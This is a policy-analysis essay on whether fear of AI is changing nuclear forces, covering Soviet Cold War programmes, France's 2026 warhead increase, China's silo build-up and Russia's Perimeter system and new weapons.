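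Most of the Soviet response ended as the fear subsided. Work on Skif stopped in 1987, after a test spacecraft failed to reach orbit. An upgraded anti-satellite system was in service from 1991 to 1993. But the project to build a gliding warhead that could evade missile defences continued after the Soviet collapse. Russia tested the warhead again in 2004 and presented it as a response to a new American missile defence.

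### Operation RYAN

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, began a worldwide search for signs that NATO was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. It called the operation RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". NATO was not preparing such an attack, but the United States was about to deploy missiles in Europe that could hit Soviet targets with very little warning.

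A computer model helped the KGB judge the danger. According to a declassified American report quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, the model used more than 40,000 weighted elements, and the Soviets were "highly dependent" on it during the war scare of 1983. Of the four cases, this is the closest to AI in that it involved software, although the software belonged to the side that was afraid. The model could do little to correct that fear because its results depended on data and weights chosen by an organisation already looking for an attack.

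Historians disagree about how much RYAN mattered. A CIA study by Fischer (1997) concludes that the Soviet fears were closer to genuine than to propaganda. The National Security Archive cites a declassified article from a CIA journal that judged them exaggerated but "scarcely insane". In a common account, RYAN helped bring the world close to nuclear war in November 1983, when NATO rehearsed a nuclear release in its Able Archer exercise. *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?* (Colom Piella, 2024) argues that this account is probably wrong. The Soviet archives remain closed, so much of the evidence comes from East German files.

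Those files do show that the operation outlasted the exercise. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records that KGB experts were still discussing RYAN with their East German colleagues in August 1984. Fear of a surprise attack clearly produced RYAN, since the operation had no other purpose. There is much less evidence that RYAN changed Soviet nuclear posture. It put spies rather than missiles on alert, and unlike the Perimeter launch system, it had no part in passing on launch orders.

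### Four tests of cause

In all four cases officials were afraid and their government acted, but the fear did not always cause the action. Four tests help to tell the difference:

1. **Timing.** Did the people who made the decision already have the fear, and did their plans change as it grew or faded?
2. **Stated reasons.** Did they give the fear as a reason, especially in private or when it was awkward to do so?
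3. **Fit.** Would the response work against the feared capability, and would it make less sense without it?
4. **Other motives.** Would the state have done the same thing anyway, because of older plans, other threats, domestic politics or pressure from industry?

The relevant date for judging whether a weapon was a response to a rival's program is when a government first approved or funded it, which may be a decade before satellites photograph it. Work on Skif began before SDI was announced in 1983, so a timeline starting that year would make Skif look like a response. Approval soon after a rival's move is stronger evidence of a reaction. The Soviets approved an aircraft-launched anti-satellite weapon in November 1984, two weeks after the second American test of a similar one.

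The reasons officials give for a decision are the easiest evidence to find, but also the easiest to misread. The Joint Chiefs and the Soviet defence industry, for example, both cited a foreign threat to get weapons they wanted. McNamara's memorandum is better evidence than a speech because he was explaining to the president why he would buy some weapons and refuse others. For a decision made today, the best substitutes for such a memorandum are budget documents, military journals and officials' testimony. If a secretive government doesn't mention a fear, that is only weak evidence that the fear played no part in its decision.

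The fit between a response and a feared weapon is most useful as evidence when the response is specific. Spinning a missile makes sense as a defence against lasers and little else, whereas extra warheads help against almost any threat to a nuclear force. As an invented example, suppose an analyst starts with even odds that a fear drove a decision. Officials then cite the fear in public, which they would do 90 percent of the time if it was the cause and 60 percent of the time if it wasn't. This raises the probability only to 60 percent. If the analyst then learns that the response is four times as likely if the fear was the cause as if it wasn't, the probability rises to 86 percent. Real evidence is seldom so independent, but one specific design choice can be stronger evidence than many speeches.

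Whether a state would have made the same change for other reasons rarely has a simple yes-or-no answer. Kennedy would have had Polaris submarines without the fear of a missile gap, but probably later. For a present decision, it is useful to compare the force a state is building with the force it had planned before the fear arose. Only the difference in size, speed or readiness could be due to the fear.

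### France's decision in 2026

On 2 March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would increase its number of nuclear warheads, which CSIS's *Macron's Île-Longue Speech* (2026) describes as the first increase since 1992. He gave no figure and said France would stop publishing the size of its arsenal. The announcement came during a period of rapid progress in AI, so it is a good case for trying out the tests.

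The timing doesn't show whether fear of AI changed France's nuclear posture. AI had improved quickly since Macron's previous nuclear speech in 2020, but Russia had also invaded Ukraine, and Donald Trump's return to office had made Europeans doubt American protection.

Macron never mentioned AI in his speech, the *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur la dissuasion*. He gave four reasons for adding warheads: competitors' improving defences, the rise of regional powers, possible coordination between adversaries, and nuclear proliferation. He justified a separate policy, "forward deterrence", mainly on the grounds of European security. Under this policy, allies can join French nuclear exercises and France can spread its nuclear-capable aircraft across their territory. Perry World House (2026) describes the added warheads and forward deterrence together as a way to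 strengthen other European states' security. Fayet (2026), in *La dissuasion nucléaire française à l'épreuve d'un nouvel ordre européen*, also suspects that a larger arsenal is partly meant to reassure allies, although French officials have always denied such a link.

Adding warheads suits the reasons Macron gave, because more warheads help against better missile defences and against two opponents at once. They would do little against AI that could find submarines. Fayet expects France either to put more warheads on each submarine missile or to build more cruise missiles for its aircraft, and France has announced no extra submarines. With more warheads on the same boats, losing one boat would mean losing more warheads. Spreading out the aircraft would help against an attacker that could find and strike their bases, but ordinary missiles already pose that threat.

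Russian and Chinese missile defences, the war in Ukraine and doubts about the United States are enough to explain France's decision to enlarge its arsenal, without any fear of AI. French officials may privately expect AI to improve those defences, but nothing they have published shows it. A similar build-up by another nuclear-armed state during an AI boom would therefore not in itself be evidence that AI caused it.

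### Where the comparison with AI is weak

The missile gap closed because intercontinental missiles needed large launch sites, which took the Soviets about two years to build. By September 1961 American intelligence had good coverage of more than half the areas where such sites were likely. Satellites cannot count software in this way, and software can improve in months. A reassuring estimate of a rival's AI might soon be out of date, so the fear could last much longer than the missile gap did.

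The Soviet Tallinn system is a closer match to the AI case, because the Americans could see the sites and still argued for years about what the system could do. They launched satellites to listen for missile-defence radars, as The Space Review recounts. The 1969 paper that played down the threat still called for intelligence on whether the Soviets might upgrade the system to stop missiles. New AI software for a rival's existing satellites would raise the same worry, and photographs would reveal even less about it.

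AI could also eventually become good enough to justify the fear. The Tallinn system was never much of a missile defence, and SDI never produced a working missile shield, but AI is still improving. A planner who knows that a rival's tracking software is mediocre today can infer little about how good it will be when his new missiles enter service.

Weapons do not always improve as fast as AI does. Perry World House argues that how fast militaries can absorb AI matters more than how fast the technology changes, and that absorbing it takes years. If so, a rival's exercises, training and new units would give some warning of a capability such as tracking mobile launchers. They would give much less warning of a cyber attack, which a small team could prepare without any change visible to outsiders.

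## Is fear of American AI changing China's forces?

Fear of American AI is more likely to affect how far China's nuclear build-up goes than to explain why it began. Xi Jinping asked for a stronger missile force in 2012, a decade before today's AI, and China had several other reasons to build one. Still, if AI is changing any country's nuclear posture, that country is most likely China. Its arsenal is growing faster than any other, and its military researchers write openly about American AI finding missiles that China has long relied on hiding.

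### What has changed since 2019

*China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) estimates that China had about 290 warheads in 2019, fewer than half of which could have hit the American mainland. The arsenal has since grown to about 620. In March 2020 China began building three fields of silos in its northern deserts, with 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. These 320 silos are for solid-fuel missiles, which can be launched faster than liquid-fuel ones because they don't need to be fueled first. China is also adding 30 silos for its older, liquid-fuel DF-5.

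Outsiders know less about what is in the silos. The Pentagon believes China has probably loaded more than 100 of the 320. Kristensen and colleagues, the Federation of American Scientists team behind the estimate of 620, searched images from several commercial satellite companies and found no sign of widespread loading. Crews could have loaded missiles when no satellite was taking pictures, though. The team can match the Pentagon's warhead count only by assigning up to 160 warheads to the new silos. In spring 2024 they saw covers over more than 30 silos at Yumen, and they connect these covers with American intelligence reports that corruption had left China with silo lids that didn't open properly.

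American forecasts of how many warheads China would have have often been too high. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency thought China could have more than 800 by 1994, but the Pentagon's estimate for 2020 was still in the low 200s. The Pentagon now expects more than 1,000 by 2030. It no longer repeats an earlier forecast of about 1,500 by 2035.

China is also getting better at detecting an attack and launching quickly. The Pentagon thinks China probably had five early-warning satellites by early 2025, two of them added recently. It also reports that China launched missiles in quick succession in tests in December 2024, and that Chinese missile units hold exercises in which they launch when warned of a nuclear strike. In a drill in November 2021, a launch battalion learned that an enemy missile would "kill" it in five minutes. The usual response is to evacuate, but the commander ordered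 his troops to launch from where they were.

The Pentagon concludes that China intends to adopt early warning counterstrike, its near-equivalent of launch on warning. Kristensen and colleagues are less sure. They point out that the battalion in the 2021 drill may have had conventional missiles, and that China could use the same equipment to disperse its forces and launch quickly in a crisis without launching on warning. They cite Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023), who argue that such signs need not mean a formal shift to a more aggressive posture. The United States and Russia also have silos, solid-fuel missiles and warning satellites, so China may simply want the same capabilities.

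China's government says its policy hasn't changed. In a November 2025 white paper, it repeated that it would never use nuclear weapons first and would keep its forces at the minimum its security required. In April 2026, it reported to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that its forces keep "a moderate level of alert" in normal times, that the Central Military Commission would raise the alert under a nuclear threat, and that China would counterstrike if it "suffers a nuclear attack". That wording suggests China would absorb the attack before responding, but it could also cover launch on warning if Chinese leaders would count missiles already in flight as an attack.

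### What Chinese researchers fear

The broadest public evidence of fear is an article published on 23 November 2026 by Chris Buckley of The New York Times, who reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese civilian and military studies. Chinese researchers warn that AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster, according to a summary of the article, *China’s military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026). Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley that Beijing sees AI making it much harder for its missiles to survive. *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles* (Noude, 2026), another summary, notes that the article contains no official Chinese statement and no proof that AI can already find the missiles.

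Buckley also quotes two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing, who wrote that AI and other technologies could let the United States cut its nuclear decision-making time from 15–30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". The Pentagon has reported an unrelated 90-second figure, which the Heritage Foundation repeats, for how quickly Chinese satellites can detect a missile after its launch. Those satellites can reportedly get an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes.

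A faster American decision would make little difference to a surprise attack planned in advance, because the attacker can take as long as it likes to decide. It would matter more against mobile launchers, which keep moving while the attacker decides and while its weapon is in flight. If a launcher averages 60 kilometres an hour and the weapon takes half an hour to arrive, cutting the decision from 15 minutes to 90 seconds shrinks the area where the launcher could be from about 6,400 square kilometres to 3,100. If the weapon takes ten minutes, the area shrinks from about 2,000 square kilometres to 400. So the researchers' prediction should worry China most if the United States also has suitable missiles nearby.

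Chinese writers were discussing the nuclear risks of AI before today's AI models existed. Yuan (2026), in *China and AI-Military Integration*, cites a 2018 paper from Tsinghua University on AI and international security, a 2019 magazine article on how AI could increase the risk of nuclear war, and a 2020 article on AI and nuclear weapons in a Chinese missile journal. Yuan uses such work to describe a fear that AI could help an enemy find and destroy mobile or hidden launchers, perhaps with conventional weapons alone. Yuan also cites a 2025 article by Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao, which is specifically about the United States, in explaining how American AI could upset the nuclear balance by exposing Chinese launchers on land and at sea, and by improving the warning that missile defences depend on.

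However, Yuan also reports that Chinese experts are generally confident that strategic stability can survive AI. One reason is that militaries have so far made only limited and tentative use of AI in nuclear systems. Another is that nuclear-armed states already protect their weapons by hardening them, hiding them and having more than they need. Yuan published in May 2026, six months before Buckley, and opinion may have shifted in between. A journalist looking for fear may also find more of it than a scholar surveying the whole debate.

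### Why the articles are weak evidence

Chinese experts' publications have been a poor guide to what their leaders are doing. Anyone relying on Chinese journals in 2020 would have predicted slow growth, but workers were already digging 320 silos. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy*, Zhao (2024) reports that shortly before the silos became public, senior experts, including leading military ones, argued that China's deterrent was still largely credible and implied that modest improvements would be enough. Many of them first heard about the silos from foreign researchers, and some specialists in general security policy dismissed the reports as Western disinformation.

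Zhao, a Carnegie Endowment researcher who used to work in Beijing, thinks Chinese experts have lost influence because Xi has concentrated power and tightened secrecy. Experts also have strong incentives to support what Xi already wants, and they often criticise American policy but seldom question China's. An article warning about American military AI is therefore safe to write, whether or not anyone in the leadership is worried.

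Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese military researchers would publish such warnings 90 percent of the time if their leaders feared American AI and 80 percent of the time if they didn't. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the leaders were afraid should then raise that to only 53 percent after seeing a warning. A hundred articles wouldn't add much more, because the same incentives affect them all.

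Some of the fear may also come from American writing. Zhao (2026), in *Untangling the Nuclear Knot*, says that Beijing's concerns have been reinforced by American academic debates about nuclear primacy, the ability to disarm an opponent, and by official American interest in limiting the damage from an enemy's retaliation. American papers on whether AI could disarm China could easily have the same effect, even if their conclusion is that it probably couldn't.

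The articles still show which arguments are available to Chinese officials. The Academy of Military Science is part of the armed forces, and a general who wanted money for more launchers could cite its work.

### Timing

China took the main steps towards a larger force before the current wave of AI:

- **December 2012.** Weeks after taking power, Xi tells the missile force to make itself "powerful". Earlier leaders had asked for a nuclear force that was "lean and effective".
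- **2015–16.** Xi turns the missile force into a full military service, the Rocket Force, and tells it to "expedite the pace of development".
- **March 2020.** Construction of the three silo fields begins.
- **March 2021.** Xi orders the armed forces to "accelerate" work on strategic deterrent systems.
- **October 2022.** Xi announces the goal of a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system". OpenAI releases ChatGPT the following month.

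Zhang and Zhao disagree about why China decided to expand its nuclear forces but largely agree about when. Zhang thinks Xi's military reforms of 2015–16 set the scale of the new force. Zhao thinks that China was considering important changes by 2014 and that Xi's visit to the Rocket Force's headquarters in 2016 was probably a milestone. In both accounts, the decision came before any of the Chinese articles on AI that Yuan cites when discussing nuclear weapons.

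The timing doesn't rule out AI as an influence on some later decisions. Some Chinese researchers were already writing about AI and hidden launchers by 2020, and an official could have read their work before approving the silos, though no public evidence suggests that any did.

China's warhead production appears to have slowed as AI improved, whereas it should have risen if fear of AI had sped up the build-up. The Pentagon's annual reports put the stockpile above 400 warheads in 2022, above 500 in 2023 and above 600 in 2024. The 2025 report put it in the low 600s through 2024 and described a slower rate of production than in previous years. The fastest reported growth came before most of the recent progress in AI. However, these estimates are too rough to rule out a small effect, and corruption or technical trouble could have held production back.

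### The reasons leaders give

Chinese leaders have said little about why they are building more nuclear weapons. When foreign researchers revealed the silos in 2021, Chinese state media dismissed them as windmills. Officials later said China was modernising its arsenal for "reliability and safety reasons". Zhao thought their reticence counted against a military explanation, because a government responding to American weapons would have good reason to say so and blame the United States.

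The 2025 white paper came closer to such an explanation. The Arms Control Association quotes its complaints about American "war-fighting capabilities" and about the United States "blurring the line between missile defense and strategic offense on purpose". The white paper also lists improvements China is making in response, including to early warning, rapid response and the ability of its nuclear forces to survive an attack. This slightly weakens Zhao's argument, although the government still did not acknowledge the build-up.

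The same white paper discusses military AI, but the passages Yuan quotes are about keeping weapons under human control and obeying humanitarian law. In his speech to the party congress in October 2022, Xi mentioned a stronger strategic deterrent alongside "unmanned intelligent combat forces". He presented both as things a strong military should have, and did not say that China needed a stronger deterrent because a rival was making progress on intelligent forces.

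Yuan also says that Beijing has called for agreements to ban the use of AI-enabled weapons against other countries' strategic assets. Of the official positions Yuan describes, this is the closest Beijing comes to admitting that it fears American AI. Such a ban would also suit China, which is still behind the United States in military AI, because it would restrict the leader more.

The Chinese government's silence about AI proves little about whether fear of American AI is changing its forces, because it may have a good reason not to mention the subject. Saying publicly that American software might find China's missiles would draw attention to a weakness, and it could encourage the United States to invest in that software.

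### What the new forces are good for

If China feared American AI mainly because it could track mobile launchers, China would probably hide those launchers better or rely on them less. Its new forces only partly match this.

| Change | Use against AI that tracks launchers | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| New silos | Some, because silos do not rely on hiding | Fear of any first strike; silos are quick to build |
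| More warheads | Some, as against almost any threat | Missile defence; great-power status |
| Warning satellites and launch drills | Little | Silo missiles need to leave before an attack lands |
| Submarines with longer-range missiles | Considerable, if they stay hidden | They can reach the United States from safer waters |
| More capable regional missiles | Little | A possible war over Taiwan |

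Moving missiles from trucks to silos makes sense for a government that no longer trusts its ability to hide trucks. But silos would give limited protection to missiles that were still in them during an American attack. Aiming two warheads at each of the 320 silos would use 640 of the roughly 1,770 warheads the United States deploys. If each warhead had an 80 percent chance of destroying its silo, about 13 silos would survive. If a third of the silos held missiles, about four of those missiles would survive.

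An attacker would have to use a large part of its arsenal to destroy the silos. They are much more useful if China can launch before the attack lands, which explains why it would want warning satellites at the same time. Both the silos and the satellites make sense as a response to accurate American missiles, with or without AI.

In some ways, fear of AI is a reason to avoid early warning counterstrike. Noude says two Chinese military institutes published an analysis in 2026 of the risk of AI amplifying false data. Yuan describes a similar worry that an enemy could tamper with the data that command systems use. A government that took these risks seriously would hesitate to launch on the basis of sensor data. If China adopts early warning counterstrike anyway, that will suggest it worries more about losing its silos than about an enemy corrupting its warnings.

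Relying more on submarines would better fit a fear of being tracked on land. In July 2026 China test-fired a missile from a submarine into the Pacific, more than 7,200 kilometres away. But the missile was probably a JL-2, which the Pentagon thinks China has already replaced on its patrolling submarines, so the test reveals little about new plans. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) says the test highlights continuing uncertainty about why China is expanding its forces.

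Measures aimed specifically at AI would be stronger evidence that fear of American AI is changing China's forces. China could design decoys to fool image-recognition software, for example, or change its launchers' routines so that software could not learn them. But outsiders would struggle to spot such measures, which are meant to mislead anyone watching from above.

### Other motives

Zhang attributes the build-up to a change in China's main adversary. China designed its 1980s force to hit Soviet cities, and stopped producing material for bombs once its leaders thought that force was sufficient. The force could barely have retaliated against the United States, but the United States was then close to being an ally. After 2011, Beijing came to see the United States as its main adversary. Chinese leaders then concluded that they could no longer rely on the old force to strike back, given American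 missile defences and counterforce weapons.

Zhao doubts that such threats can explain the speed and size of the expansion. American capabilities improved gradually, and China did not expand its forces significantly after Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1983 or after the United States withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. The Carnegie Endowment (2021) noted that China had worried about missile defence and conventional precision weapons for decades while its leaders put other priorities first. Zhang's account partly answers Zhao's objection, because China's main enemy in 1983 was the Soviet Union. But the long delay shows that fear alone was not enough and that leaders also had to be willing to pay for a larger force.

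Missile defence is a plausible reason for China to build more warheads, but a weaker reason to build silos. Zhao notes that China could have countered American defences more cheaply with manoeuvring missiles, better decoys, or launches from directions that American radars and interceptors cover poorly. Russia, which has the same worry, developed new kinds of delivery system instead of building hundreds of silos. Still, extra missiles that survive a first strike do help to overwhelm a defence. The American Golden Dome programme began too late to have caused China to build the silos, but it could affect how many of them China fills with missiles.

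Fear of **conventional precision weapons** would explain the location of China's new silo fields especially well. The fields are deeper inside the country than nearly all its other bases for intercontinental missiles, and American conventional cruise missiles can't reach them. In 2019 the United States left the treaty that had banned it from having land-based intermediate-range missiles, and showed interest in placing conventional ones near China. Construction of the silos began only a year later, so the American move may have strengthened a plan that already existed. Distance does not protect the silos completely. CSIS describes how Ukraine, after 18 months of preparation, launched small drones from cargo trucks inside Russia and hit nuclear-capable bombers.

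China's fear of American precision missiles is hard to separate from fear of AI. A conventional missile has to land much closer to a launcher than a nuclear one does to destroy it, so better tracking makes conventional weapons much more threatening. In 2016 a Chinese officer could have worried about these missiles without thinking much about AI, but an officer with the same worry in 2026 is probably also thinking about the software that would guide them.

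Taiwan best explains China's interest in nuclear weapons for regional use. Zhao describes a concern that the United States might use a few small nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over the island. China's threat to destroy American cities might not deter that, so China may want to be able to respond on the same scale. The Pentagon thinks China is probably seeking warheads with yields below 10 kilotons, and that its DF-26 regional missile could carry them. But China's more than 300 silos for intercontinental missiles have no direct role in such an exchange. Taiwan is relevant to the silos mainly because it makes a war with the United States more likely.

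**Great-power status** is the motive Zhao stresses most. In 2016 Xi called nuclear weapons a "strategic pillar" of China's standing as a great power, and he has praised Russia for putting its nuclear forces first even when its economy was weak. Zhao thinks Xi expects a larger arsenal to make the United States more cautious and more willing to accept China's rise. Silos suit this aim because China can build them faster than submarines and because American satellites can count them. The theory's weakness is that both secrecy and openness would fit it, since Zhao says Beijing denies the build-up to deflect pressure but expects Washington to notice it anyway.

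Some American officials suspect that China is seeking nuclear parity with the United States. *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities* (Schneider, 2026) quotes Christopher Yeaw as saying in February 2026 that China "may achieve parity within the next four or five years". To match the 1,770 warheads that the United States deploys, China would have to add about 230 a year for five years and deploy its entire stockpile. That is well above the Pentagon's forecast. Kristensen and colleagues see no evidence that the expansion will lead to parity, and Zhao finds no sign of that goal in Chinese leaders' statements.

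Zhang's and Zhao's accounts are largely compatible. Rivalry with the United States made old weaknesses look dangerous, and Xi was readier than his predecessors to spend money fixing them. Together the two accounts explain the build-up without reference to AI, but they imply different things about what China will do next. If Zhang is right that survival is the main concern, better American tracking should push China to build more. If Zhao is right, China's plans depend more on its political relations with Washington, and an American lead in AI would matter partly as another sign that the United States wants to hold China back.

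### What fear of AI could still change

Fear of American AI almost certainly did not start China's nuclear build-up, but it could help keep it going. Zhao thinks China has no fixed final size for its arsenal and reviews its needs step by step as conditions change. More than half of the new silos may still be empty. Officers who want to fill them can now argue that road-mobile launchers are no longer safe, much as the Soviet defence industry used the Strategic Defense Initiative to win support for projects it already had. The Rocket Force, the navy, the air force and their suppliers all have an interest in making such arguments.

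There is less reason to think that fear of AI has sped anything up. Warhead production seems to have slowed, and nearly all warheads are still in storage. If the fear led China to raise its alert level, the first signs might be more launchers on patrol or more frequent movements of warheads to missile bases. Xi's distrust of his own officers gives him a reason not to raise the alert level.

The effect on arms control could be larger. Noude reports Buckley's suggestion that fear of AI may make China less willing to accept limits on its arsenal. Suppose China wants 100 warheads to survive a first strike. If it expects half its arsenal to survive, it needs 200 warheads and could comfortably accept a limit of 600. If it expects only a tenth to survive, it needs 1,000, and accepting the same limit would look reckless. A government that cannot tell which estimate will be right in ten years has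 good reason to refuse any fixed limit.

But China avoided such limits long before it worried about AI. Zhao says it was reluctant for decades even to hold official talks on nuclear stability, reportedly because it feared giving away secrets or being exploited by a stronger rival. More recently it has insisted on improving political relations first. China also has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia, so it has an obvious reason to object to equal restraint. Fear of AI would make an agreement harder to reach, but removing that fear would not be enough to produce one.

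It may become clearer around 2030 whether fear of American AI is changing China's forces. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China has enough bomb material for about 1,000 warheads and would need to produce more to go far beyond that. Zhang considers material a weaker constraint than many assume. If China decides to go well past 1,000, it will do so knowing what American AI can do, so the timing will no longer count against AI as a cause.

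## Is fear of American AI changing Russia's forces?

Russia's forces show even less sign than China's of responding to American AI. Russia's systems for launching quickly, and for retaliating after its leaders are dead, date from the 1980s or earlier, and Putin announced its most unusual new weapons in 2018. The war in Ukraine has since given Russia more urgent worries, including drones that have destroyed some of its bombers. Russian researchers write about AI helping an enemy to find and attack nuclear forces, but they mostly describe it as worsening older threats.

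### How quickly Russia could launch

The three briefcases used to authorise a Russian launch are terminals of a command network called Kazbek. The missile forces need codes from at least two of them, according to *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems* (Ryabikhin, 2019). Newer equipment is meant to send launch orders straight to each launcher.

Most accounts say that Russia can launch on warning and has been able to for decades. Podvig (1994) called the option a long-standing part of both Soviet and American strategy. An older Federation of American Scientists page, *Strategic Command and Control*, says the Russian system can obtain permission to launch within ten minutes. In a 2015 article republished by the Carnegie Endowment, Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, saw no reason to think that either Russia or the United States had given up the option.

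A former official of the Soviet commission that oversaw weapons programmes gave a different account. He said the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning. When sensors reported an attack, leaders could issue a preliminary command that made a launch possible, but missiles would leave only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. The country would have lost some of its missiles in a real attack, but the rule protected it against false alarms. Outsiders don't know whether Russia still follows it.

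Russia's published doctrine, which Putin updated in November 2024, is compatible with both accounts. Kristensen and colleagues list five conditions under which it says Russia could use nuclear weapons:

1. Russia has reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking it or an ally.
2. An enemy uses nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies or its forces abroad.
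3. An enemy's actions affect critical state or military sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response.
4. A conventional attack critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus.
5. Russia has reliable data that a massed launch of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons has crossed its border.

None of the conditions mentions AI. The third could cover a cyber attack on the command network, but both it and the first were already in Russia's 2020 doctrine in much the same words. The fifth is new, and lets Russia respond to warning of slower weapons, which may not be nuclear. Ukraine was already sending large numbers of drones into Russia by then, so the war explains this change better than AI does. Kristensen and colleagues also attribute the broader wording to the war, and say it is unclear whether the Russian military has changed its plans.

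### Perimeter

A leader who waits for the first explosions may not live long enough to order retaliation. The Soviet Union built Perimeter (*Perimetr* in Russian), often called the Dead Hand, to solve this problem. Beudot, in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, says it went on duty in 1985, while Ryabikhin, citing the Russian defence ministry, gives 1986.

Soviet leaders in the early 1980s feared that the United States was willing to start a nuclear war. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) links the machine, called Perimeter, to this fear and to Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative. The initiative can't have been the original reason for Perimeter, because Soviet engineers had been developing it since the 1970s. The original reason was more likely fear of a decapitation strike from submarines near the Soviet coast.

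The published accounts, which rely largely on former Soviet insiders, describe roughly this sequence:

1. Senior officials switch the system on in a crisis.
2. Sensors look for the light, ground shocks and air pressure of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
3. If there have been explosions and the line to the General Staff is dead, authority to launch passes to the officers on duty in a deep bunker.
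4. The officers fire command missiles, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads and broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

The officers in the bunker are the main human check once the system is on. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the Soviet arms programmes, told ABC News in *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* that people called the officers the "human firewall" and that the system "wasn't fully automatic". Experts disagree about whether these officers would stop to think or follow their drill. People may matter less further down the chain. Beudot writes that the command missiles could launch weapons from silos whose crews were dead.

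Ryabikhin repeats an unconfirmed report that AI software runs the central part of Perimeter. The task as described would not need AI, because a few fixed rules could check whether officials had switched the system on, whether there had been explosions and whether the communications line had gone dead.

Two of Thompson's sources said the Soviet Union built Perimeter partly to restrain its own leaders. Leaders who knew retaliation was certain would have less reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. One source said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads". This would explain why the Soviet Union kept the system secret from the United States, even though secrecy made it useless as a deterrent. It also means that delegating authority can lower the risk of a hasty launch, although it raises the risk of an unauthorised one.

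Little is certain about Perimeter's present state. In 2009 Thompson told ABC News that it was still in place but on lower alert. General Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's missile forces, confirmed in 2011 that it was on combat duty. The command missiles at Yurya are more recent evidence that Russia still values this kind of backup. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists three of a new type, Sirena-M, in service since 2022, although it does not identify them as part of Perimeter. Russia has not disclosed which sensors Perimeter now uses, when officials would switch it on, or whether anyone has updated its software.

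American advances in cyber attack could worry the people who maintain Perimeter. An attacker who cut the line to the General Staff would meet one of Perimeter's conditions for giving its officers authority to launch. But the sensors would also have to report explosions, and faking a ground shock at many sites is harder than cutting a cable. An attacker might instead try to stop the sensors' data from reaching the bunker, which would make Perimeter fail to launch rather than launch by mistake.

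### Burevestnik, Poseidon and Sarmat

Three new weapons have attracted most of the attention, and all of them are late.

**Burevestnik** is a nuclear-powered cruise missile meant to fly almost any distance. After nearly a dozen failed tests, Russia claimed a successful flight of more than 14,000 kilometres in October 2025. The Bulletin expects it to enter service in 2028. By March 2026 Russia had built nine launch pads for it beside a nuclear storage site north of Moscow, but only four of the nine garages for its launchers.

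**Poseidon** is a nuclear-powered torpedo. Russia tested it in October 2025 and has launched two submarines that can reportedly carry six each, but Kristensen and colleagues did not think it was operational as of March 2026.

**Sarmat** is a more traditional weapon, a large silo-based missile that will replace one from 1988. Russia first planned to deploy it in 2018. One test in 2024 badly damaged the launch silo, and another failed in 2025, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. In May 2026 Russia announced a successful test, the first known success since April 2022.

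Burevestnik and Poseidon make most sense as answers to missile defence. Burevestnik, a cruise missile that can approach from any direction, could fly around radars and interceptors, and Poseidon, a torpedo, avoids them altogether. They would add only 21 warheads if each launch pad held one Burevestnik and each submarine carried six Poseidons. Russia has about 810 strategic warheads in storage, so it could add far more by mounting these on its existing missiles and bombers.

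Neither weapon looks like a response to AI that can find launchers. Poseidon would at least be hidden at sea, but Burevestnik's launch pads are at a fixed site that an American analyst identified from satellite images. A government worried mainly about being found would be unlikely to have put its new missile there.

The Carnegie Endowment reported in January 2026 that the Kremlin also believes the two weapons give it political leverage over the United States. A month later, Carnegie noted that the share of modern weapons in Russia's triad had fallen from 95 to 92 percent, and that Putin seemed more interested in the new systems than in this decline.

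### What Russian researchers say about AI

Russian officials have rarely said in public that American AI threatens their nuclear forces. In 2018, Putin justified the new weapons by pointing to American missile defence. According to *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization* (Stefanovich, 2025), the 2024 doctrine mentions drones, hypersonic weapons, directed-energy weapons such as lasers, and anti-satellite weapons. The article doesn't include AI in that list, although AI is one of its main subjects.

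Russian researchers are more explicit. In 2023 the European Leadership Network's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* surveyed Russian military and foreign policy journals. One concern it found was that drones using AI could attack nuclear forces or their command systems.

A fuller account appears in *Strategic Review 2025* (Bogdanov, Dobreva and colleagues, 2026), a yearbook from two Moscow institutes, edited by the arms control scholar Alexei Arbatov. In its chapter on military AI, Natalia Romashkina and Dmitry Stefanovich write that the greatest threat at the strategic level may come from AI that uses large constellations of satellites to provide reconnaissance and targeting in real time. They add that the attacker would need weapons that could quickly reach the most remote places where Russia's forces patrol.

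Russia's size makes this condition hard to meet. A cruise missile fired from 1,800 kilometres away at 900 kilometres an hour takes two hours to arrive, and a launcher averaging 60 kilometres an hour could by then be 120 kilometres from where a satellite saw it. A drone released 20 kilometres away and flying at 120 kilometres an hour would arrive in ten minutes. Romashkina and Stefanovich think Ukraine's 2025 attack on Russian bombers shows that someone could use weapons hidden near their targets in this way.

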